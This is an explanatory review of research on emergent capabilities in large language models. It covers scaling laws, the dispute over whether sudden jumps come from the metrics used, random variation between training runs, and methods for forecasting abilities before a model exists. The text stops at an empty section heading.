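# Predicting and Characterizing Emergent Capabilities of Foundation Models

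## What did the Stanford report ask about emergence, and why is it hard to answer?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. Developers choose a language model's size, training text and training procedure, but the model can learn to translate or do arithmetic without anyone programming those abilities. Developers often find out what a new model can do only by testing it. Researchers who study emergent capabilities try to describe such abilities and, where possible, predict them before the model exists.

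Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for models such as BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than a hundred authors at Stanford University. They chose the name because such a model is unfinished in itself but serves as the common base of many products. In their chapter on AI safety, they called for research on "characterizing and forecasting" what these models can do. What developers could already forecast at the time helps explain why this is difficult.

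### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or short runs of digits. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens. During pretraining, the model goes through an enormous collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

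The pretraining loss is the model's average error at this task. For each position one takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, reverses the sign, and averages over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it one tenth would have 2.30. Lower is better. (Another name for the same quantity is log-perplexity.)

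This number falls in a remarkably regular way as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large set of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and fitted simple formulas to the results. When neither data nor training time holds the model back, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N as

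L(N) = (K / N)^0.076

where K is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. A similar formula holds for the amount of training data, and another for computing power, where the exponent is 0.050, so that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall and treats the whole law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one range of experiments to another. Within its range, though, a developer can train a few small models, draw a line through their losses and read off roughly where a much larger one will land.

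### Emergence in the Stanford sense

Bommasani and colleagues define emergence broadly, as system behavior that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". They describe the recent history of AI as a steady increase in how much of a system arises this way.

With the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, programmers stopped spelling out how to perform a task and let an algorithm infer the method from examples. Experts still had to choose the algorithm's inputs. In computer vision, they wrote code that turned raw pixels into more informative quantities, called features. From about 2010, deep neural networks took in the pixels directly and formed their own features during training. With foundation models, whose era the report dates from the end of 2018, whole functions began to emerge. The report's main example is in-context learning, in which a user describes a task in the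 prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model performs it on new cases without any change to its parameters.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could do very little in-context learning. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion and could do a great deal. Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 for in-context learning or anticipated it, but the claim about anticipation goes too far. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier attempts at in-context learning had given poor results, such as 4 percent on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions. They thought it plausible that the ability would grow strongly with scale, and they trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis. So they expected improvement, but they were still far from knowing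 which tasks it would make possible.

The scaling law would not have given us the list either. For the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the formula above predicts a loss about 30 percent lower, but that figure does not indicate that people would be able to instruct the larger model in plain English.

### Three obstacles

Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons why characterizing and forecasting capabilities is hard. One is that nobody can list all the uses of a general model in advance, because users will think of new ones later. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of the game AI Dungeon. Its makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) for fantasy role-playing. The game still had most of GPT-3's abilities, and players found that with the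 right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject.

Abilities also change unexpectedly with scale, even within a single application. Ganguli and colleagues cite three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family: models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and the full model got 80 percent. Researchers disagree about how much of such a jump reflects a change in ability and how much comes from the way answers are scored. Either way, a smooth loss curve does not rule out a jump. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. Suppose that the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000 of the training text, and that a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty. Its average loss falls by about 0.00007,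 too little to notice on the curve.

Experts have also misjudged what scale alone would do. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out that Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, later scored well above chance on that test.

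The remaining obstacle is that even when the model and the application are both fixed, it is hard to establish what the model can do. Users of GPT-3 noticed in 2020 that it became much better at addition if they put commas in the numbers. 8302080 and 8,302,080 are the same number, but a language model receives them as different sequences of tokens. GPT-3's tokenizer was especially inconsistent with digits. Its vocabulary came from merging characters that often occur together, so one three-digit number might have its own token while the next did not, and four-digit numbers were split in several different ways. Commas break a long number into groups of at most three digits, which makes the tokens more regular.

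Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured how tokenization affects arithmetic in GPT-3's successors. Their tokenizer splits numbers more consistently than GPT-3's, but it groups digits in threes from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. With commas it becomes 8, 302 and 080, and the digits of the two numbers and of their sum line up. On random additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight worked examples in the prompt, commas raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and that of GPT-4 from 84.4 to 98.9 percent. To test whether the models had simply seen more numbers with commas, or whether the additional tokens gave them more room to compute, Singh and Strouse tried other separators on GPT-3.5. Spaces, dots, dollar signs and hash marks in the same places worked about as well as commas, whereas separators that kept the left-to-right grouping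 did not help. Without commas, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25 percent of the time when the sum had more digits than either of the numbers being added, so a tester who happened to choose such sums would have concluded that it could hardly add.

A run of correct answers on such a test therefore shows that a model has an ability, but a run of wrong answers may show only that the tester chose a bad format. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out an ability that a model already has, and this work has no natural end point. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to assert that any given task is beyond models like GPT-3, because no one can try every prompt.

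### Why it mattered for safety

An analyst who wants to argue that a model cannot cause a disaster has to make that sort of assertion. Bommasani and colleagues also worried about homogenization, the trend toward building many systems on the same few models. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a handful of models, and Google's search engine already relied on BERT. This is efficient because one improvement to the base model can benefit everything built on it, but a flaw spreads the same way. If several critical services run on the same model, an undiscovered weakness could make them fail together, and it could disable a backup along with the system it protects. They thought the models of their day might be far from posing such large-scale risks, but they were concerned about what would follow if developers kept building products on a model without knowing its abilities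 and defects.

### Several meanings of "emergent"

The best-known definition in the later literature is narrower. Wei and colleagues, including Bommasani and two others from the Stanford report, call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance.

The two definitions overlap, but each covers cases that the other leaves out. If translation improves gradually with model size, without anyone having trained the models to translate, that is emergence in the Stanford sense but not an emergent ability for Wei and colleagues. Conversely, they count instruction following as an emergent ability, citing an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models on tasks phrased as instructions. The training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around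 100 billion. The researchers intended to produce the behavior, so the surprise was the size at which the training began to work.

Wei and colleagues add that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". This claim is only about extending the curve of scores, and it leaves open whether some other measurement on small models could predict them. They also say that better training data may lower the threshold for an ability, so the threshold isn't fixed.

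Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, sort the claims in this literature into three types: sharp improvements with scale, abilities for which nobody specifically trained the model, and internal "world models" that form as a by-product of predicting tokens. The standard example of a world model is a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to form an internal picture of the board, though a later study described what it had formed as a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues consider none of the three types sufficient as it stands. In physics, they argue, a property is emergent when it permits a new and much shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by bulk quantities such as pressure and can ignore the individual molecules.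 By the same standard, an emergent ability in a language model should have a compact internal mechanism that explains the behavior without reference to billions of separate parameters. They consider abruptness irrelevant, because a half-written computer program may also do nothing until someone adds the last line, and people don't call that emergence.

Their standard is demanding. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt it in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey that finds no consensus on the definition of emergence, and report that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against it. For forecasting, the strict definition is mainly useful as a hint about where to look, because a mechanism inside the network might be visible before the ability appears in test scores. It does not settle what a developer needs to know in advance, since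 an ability that arises gradually and without an elegant mechanism can still be dangerous or useful and come as a surprise.

### What there is to forecast

Much of the disagreement over whether capabilities are predictable comes from treating three different prediction targets as one. The easiest target is overall strength, meaning the pretraining loss or an average over a broad set of tests. Scaling laws were made for this target, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged that scale partly predicts such averages. Ganguli and colleagues argue that this regularity makes it reasonable to spend large sums on a training run, because the developer knows roughly how much better the model will be, though not which tasks it will be better at.

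Forecasting a model's score on a known test takes another step, which is to predict that score from the loss or the compute. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes how average performance on the 202 tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench tends to improve with scale, while performance on a single task may improve gradually or abruptly, stay level, get worse or fluctuate. But because the test already exists, forecasters can run it on smaller models first, and anyone can check the prediction once the large model is ready.

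If nobody has thought to test for an ability, there are no scores from smaller models to extrapolate from and no agreed moment at which a forecast fails. The ability may go unnoticed long after release. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that a model's creators and users may be unaware of most of what it can do. To illustrate, they gave language models records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. They chose this task because people did not typically use language models for it and, in the researchers' view, should not. A developer could have predicted benchmark scores very accurately without ever testing the model on this task.

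## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make it look so?

Wei and colleagues popularized the idea that language models gain abilities suddenly with a set of graphs published in 2022. Each graph plotted several models' scores on one task against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The horizontal axis showed compute on a logarithmic scale, so equal distances represent equal multiples.

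One task combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it until they reached about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. PaLM needed 2.5 × 10^24 operations to succeed on the test of word meanings that GPT-3 had failed.

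Wei and colleagues based their claim about extrapolation on graphs like these. They expected further scaling to bring more such abilities, most likely on tasks that every model of the time failed. But they also reported that a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, so the threshold did not depend on size alone. And on six tasks with apparent jumps, the loss on the correct answers was already improving with scale among small models whose scores were still flat. They suggested that a strict scoring rule might hide gradual progress, but considered this an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

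### The case for a "mirage"

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the scoring rule the main explanation. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p. If mistakes at different tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^L. The probability p rises smoothly as the loss falls, since it equals e^(−loss) for the token in question. For an answer of ten tokens the formula gives these results:

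| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the top row down, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that treating token errors as independent is a simplification, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

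Short tests make the climb look even steeper. A test with 100 questions can only give scores in steps of one percentage point. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on such a test about nine times out of ten, the same as a model with no ability. It would take thousands of questions to tell the two apart reliably. Gaps between model sizes add to the effect. Of the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query, the second largest had 6.7 billion parameters and the largest had 175 billion.

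They tested the explanation by giving these four models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they required an exact match, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer), and the scores improved smoothly instead. With more test questions, even the small models' exact-match scores were above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

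Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-Bench, the source of many of the claimed abilities. Of its 39 preferred metrics, only four showed emergent abilities in a list that Wei had annotated by hand, and two of those four accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. One was exact match, and the other, used for multiple-choice tasks, gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise. This concentration suggests that the scoring may create the jumps, although a metric applied to many tasks also has more chances to show one. LaMDA's outputs were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. When they replaced the multiple-choice metric with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer, the jumps they examined disappeared.

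Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. But when they counted the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced another jump in networks that classify handwritten characters, this time by giving credit only if a network got every image in a group right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that they had, and wrote that large models may still have emergent abilities and that their criticism concerned the cases published so far.

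### When only a fully correct answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post written a year after the original paper, Wei accepted that some jumps vanish under softer metrics but argued that they can still matter. The correct answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and Wei argued that 37 may be closer than −2.591 but is just as useless, and that any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Wei also pointed to tasks where the jump remained under softer metrics. When models had to transliterate from the phonetic alphabet, for example, the loss curve bent sharply at a certain scale.

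*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares a model gaining an ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply around one meter. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they consist of a chain of steps, and one error can ruin the result. By the formula above, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a chain of 100 steps in 37 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed in 90 percent. For the user, only the second model can do the job, even though the two differ by less than one percentage point per step.

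The formula would help with forecasting if one knew the steps in advance, but according to the post, people often don't know how to break a task into simpler parts until they have solved it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised the related objection in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the critique gives no way to predict which metrics will rise abruptly, or when. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that the underlying progress can be gradual, but a forecaster would still have to work out from the gradual measure when the strict score will rise. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this.

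### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied differently in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They suspected that model size was the wrong thing to plot scores against, since a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on little. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared their pretraining loss with their scores on twelve tests. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of size.

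On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. The multiple-choice format cannot fully explain the delay, because scores on a reading test with the same format improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the scores rose later because the four tests are harder.

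Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics to see whether the threshold came from the scoring. The probability of the correct option stayed flat while the loss was above the threshold and rose once the loss fell below it. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the loss reached the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement does not reflect any knowledge of the answers. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 on a four-option test whose correct answers are evenly spread. A model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress, and the tested models did not score below 0.75 until the loss had passed the threshold.

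This is good evidence that a softer metric does not always show gradual improvement where a stricter one shows none. It is weaker evidence that abilities appear suddenly, since scores rose gradually after the threshold. The loss threshold of 2.2 also applies only to this set of models, because pretraining loss depends on the tokenizer and the text. A developer with different data could not use that number as a warning sign.

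### Lucky and unlucky training runs

These graphs usually show only one training run for each model size, which is a weakness because training involves chance. The network's parameters start at random values, and the text arrives in random order. A number called the seed determines both, and repeating a run with another seed can produce a model with different abilities.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that mostly could not.

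An ability can seem to appear suddenly just because training runs cluster into successes and failures. Suppose that 40 percent of runs succeed at one model size and 60 percent at the next. The average score rises only moderately, but the most common result changes from failure to success. Someone who trains one model per size may get a failure and then a success, and conclude that an ability has emerged. On a related counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed produced an abrupt curve and another an almost straight one, although the training data and settings were the same. They did find a real minimum size for addition, since successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers. But this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph of single runs would have put the threshold too high.

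Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous counterpart of exact match. The models still fell into two clusters, so the clusters did not come from strict scoring.

For a more realistic test, they started from two finished language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, because hundreds of runs with large models would cost too much. They reset the last layers to random values, 80 times for each setting, and retrained each resulting model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the smaller models split into a group near zero and a group at 25 percent or more. All the larger ones reached about 25 percent or better. Guessing yields 25 percent, so the split mainly separates models that had relearned to give a valid multiple-choice answer from models that had not. This difference in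 behavior is real, but it is weak evidence on whether knowledge of law or chemistry also appears suddenly.

### Inside a single run

Zhao and colleagues compared models at the end of training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, asked when during training an ability appears. For this part of their work, they examined existing models from Pythia, an open family whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. *PolyPythias* (2025) had added 45 runs to the family, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

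The tasks were simple. In one, the prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply that token. In others, the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people a sentence referred to. Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt for each task and looked for the earliest checkpoint at which the model ranked the correct token first.

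All ten runs at the two largest sizes learned to copy the string, but at different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned it. Larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues also tracked a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run.

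To find out what had changed, they used a test called patching, which depends on how a transformer combines information from different parts of a prompt. Each layer has several attention heads. At every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and mixes information from them in those proportions. These weights are the head's attention pattern. In the copying task, one head came to put its weight on the preceding token, and another on the token the model should copy.

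Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one but leaving all parameters unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. They repeated this for each head. When they patched in the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance.

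The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed for the task, and its main limitation was where its heads attended. Choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt could exaggerate this result, but in a check on the copying task, the heads selected for different prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as random selections would.

A separate experiment helps explain why such patterns form abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output bit depended on three of sixteen input bits, so they knew the correct attention pattern in advance. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly when a model learned which inputs determined another output bit. When they biased the attention heads toward the correct pattern from the start, the models learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

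The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues examined all had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. They leave open whether more sophisticated abilities appear in the same way. An ability such as writing a working program presumably draws on many skills, which might not all appear together.

### How smooth averages hide abrupt changes

If many small skills each appear suddenly but at different times, their average rises gradually. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this happens throughout training. They developed a method for finding groups of examples whose losses change together, and applied it to artificial arithmetic and English text. Within these groups they found sudden improvements that were not visible in the overall loss curve. The same reasoning applies to the Pythia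 results. Baherwani and colleagues found that even prompts for the same task improved suddenly at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would have risen more smoothly.

This may be why studies of whole benchmarks tend to find fewer abrupt changes. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that on BIG-Bench tasks where scores jump between finished models, performance improves fairly smoothly during training. *PolyPythias* likewise describes training as largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

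Both sides of the dispute can be right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that strict scoring, short tests and widely spaced model sizes can make steady progress look like a jump, and that this accounts for well-known examples such as GPT-3's arithmetic. The studies of seeds and checkpoints show that an ability can still arrive abruptly in a particular run, even under a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It leaves open which changes in behavior reflect a real change in mechanism. Berti and colleagues recommend testing this by intervening on the mechanism and seeing whether the behavior changes, as the patching test does for a few very simple abilities.

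For a developer, chance may matter more than the shape of the curve. Training a frontier model is too expensive to repeat with many seeds, so the developer sees only one of the possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast has to cover both the probability that a run will acquire the ability and how well a successful run will perform.

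## Which methods forecast an ability before it appears, and how well do they work?

### The GPT-4 coding forecast

While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI registered a forecast of how well it would write short Python programs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains the method. The test was HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. OpenAI measured pass rates for smaller models, none of which had used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and fitted the formula

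−average of log(pass rate) = α / C^k

Here C is the training compute, the average runs over the problems, and α and k are positive constants chosen to fit the data. If ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, a typical pass rate would go from 1 percent to 10, 32, 56 and 75 percent with successive tenfold increases. So a simple law can describe a score that starts near zero and then climbs quickly. A forecaster can detect the 1 percent pass rate by sampling enough attempts from a small model.

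The method fails when the pass rate is zero, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts, and made no forecast for problems that the small models never solved. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

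The same report describes a task on which extrapolation would have given the wrong forecast. In Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and has to say whether it was worth taking. If someone accepts a 90 percent chance of losing $50 for a 10 percent chance of winning $5 and happens to win, the right answer is still no. But in the prompt's worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can get all of those right by looking only at the outcome. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models start near chance on this task and fall below it at around 10^22 training operations, a decline that GPT-4 reversed.

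### Why scores are harder to forecast than loss

On a multiple-choice test, a model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still switch to a wrong one. The made-up numbers below show how this happens. Each is the probability that a model gives to an option as the continuation of the text, and the remaining probability goes to text other than the four options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
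|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Strongest rival | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Third option | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fourth option | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Right answer's share of the four | 40% | 36% |
| Result | correct | wrong |

The loss on the right answer has improved, as expected from a scaling law, but the score has dropped from one to zero. The Brier score, a softer metric calculated from each option's share of the four options' total probability, has also worsened, from 0.50 to 0.62.

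*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40 percent of the questions. The correlations were weaker still for plain right-or-wrong scoring.

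Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so gains and losses need not balance. They found that the probabilities of wrong options also tend to rise with compute, which might make them predictable. But among questions where the right answer has the same probability, the probabilities of the wrong options can differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster would need a separate curve for every wrong option of every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether anyone can fit them.

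Forecasts of downstream performance from pretraining loss have a mixed record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published data on how pretraining loss relates to scores on downstream tasks, which developers use to test a model after pretraining. The scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely.

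### Fitting the scores directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, got better results by leaving out the loss and relating scores to compute in one step. They first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a four-option test, 40 percent correct becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. They then fit

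−log(rescaled accuracy) = A / C^α

with separate constants A and α for each benchmark. This is close to OpenAI's formula, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on single problems, while Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the score on the whole test.

They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks, including science questions, math word problems and coding. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest, on the math word problems, was 5.6. They also tried the usual two-step method, which predicts the probability of the right answer from compute and then the score from that probability. Its average error was more than 4 points, against 1.5 for the direct formula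 in the same comparison. They attribute the larger error to the second step amplifying the errors of the first.

This doesn't refute Lourie and colleagues, because the conditions were unusually favorable. All the models in the main comparison had the same design, the same mixture of training data, and 20 training tokens per parameter. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on web text alone, scores on math and code stayed at chance, so the curves from the first set would not have predicted them. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, since lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore estimate how fast an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

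It also applies only to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Most models that people use have gone through post-training, such as fine-tuning on instructions, which can raise scores a great deal without changing the pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected the results of thousands of open models on six benchmarks and fitted an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, placed so that about 98 percent of models at any level of compute fall below it. At 10^24 operations, for example, the attainable score is about 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on the hardest level of a competition math set.

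Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a curve holds for later models by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In math, too many new models scored above it. For models with 13 billion parameters, they estimate that the attainable score on the hard math problems rose from 3 percent at the start of their data to 94 percent at the end. Part of that rise may come from longer training, which adds compute without adding parameters, but they also found that the math curve moved at fixed compute. They checked the curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already covered. Their method therefore tests whether the relation lasts as training methods change, which is useful for planning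 a budget, but it provides little evidence about a model larger than any before it.

### Fine-tuning models that still fail

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether such models can still be used to predict when a later one will succeed. Their answer relies on a pattern they found in the OpenLLaMA models. Fine-tuning on examples of a task raised weaker models above chance on it, and with more examples, even weaker models rose above chance.

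They describe each model by its pretraining loss L and assume that its score stays flat until the loss falls below a threshold E, then rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The forecast takes three steps. They fine-tune a series of weak checkpoints on random subsets of the task's training data, the smallest often containing a few hundred examples. Then they fit a curve that relates the threshold to the number of examples D:

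E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The last step is to extend this curve down to the handful of examples that fit into a prompt. The threshold there is the forecast for a model with no fine-tuning on the task.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared its forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion. The tasks were MMLU, math word problems, a common sense test, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in pretraining loss. The researchers then removed the strongest of the small checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It succeeded with less compute than the first successful model had needed, by a factor of 4.3 on MMLU, 3.9 on the math problems, 2.3 on grammar, and 1.9 on common sense.

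A margin of 0.1 is generous, because under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, lowering a loss of 1.8 by that amount takes about three times the compute. A forecast could therefore count as a success and still be wrong about the necessary compute by a factor of three. Many of the errors were much smaller than the margin. On the math problems, however, one forecast just missed the margin although another, made with weaker models, had met it, which suggests that luck played some part.

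Snell and colleagues also used their fine-tuning method to estimate when models would begin to succeed on APPS, a difficult coding benchmark on which the three LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16 percent of the problems. They put the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta were to train larger models on the same data. They had no such model to test the prediction on. They also do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that further pretraining would have brought about, or it may draw out an ability that is already there, in which case the method would be a form of elicitation.

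Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert. A model may predict these tokens well even if it cannot solve the problem itself. The measure changes smoothly during training and requires no fine-tuning. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model, they forecast its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute, although the new measure gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks.

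Patel and colleagues need early scores to learn how the measure translates into accuracy, so they have not shown that the method works when all of those scores are at chance. They also did not use it to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests, and their forecasts applied to a single training run, not to a larger model.

### Watching for precursors

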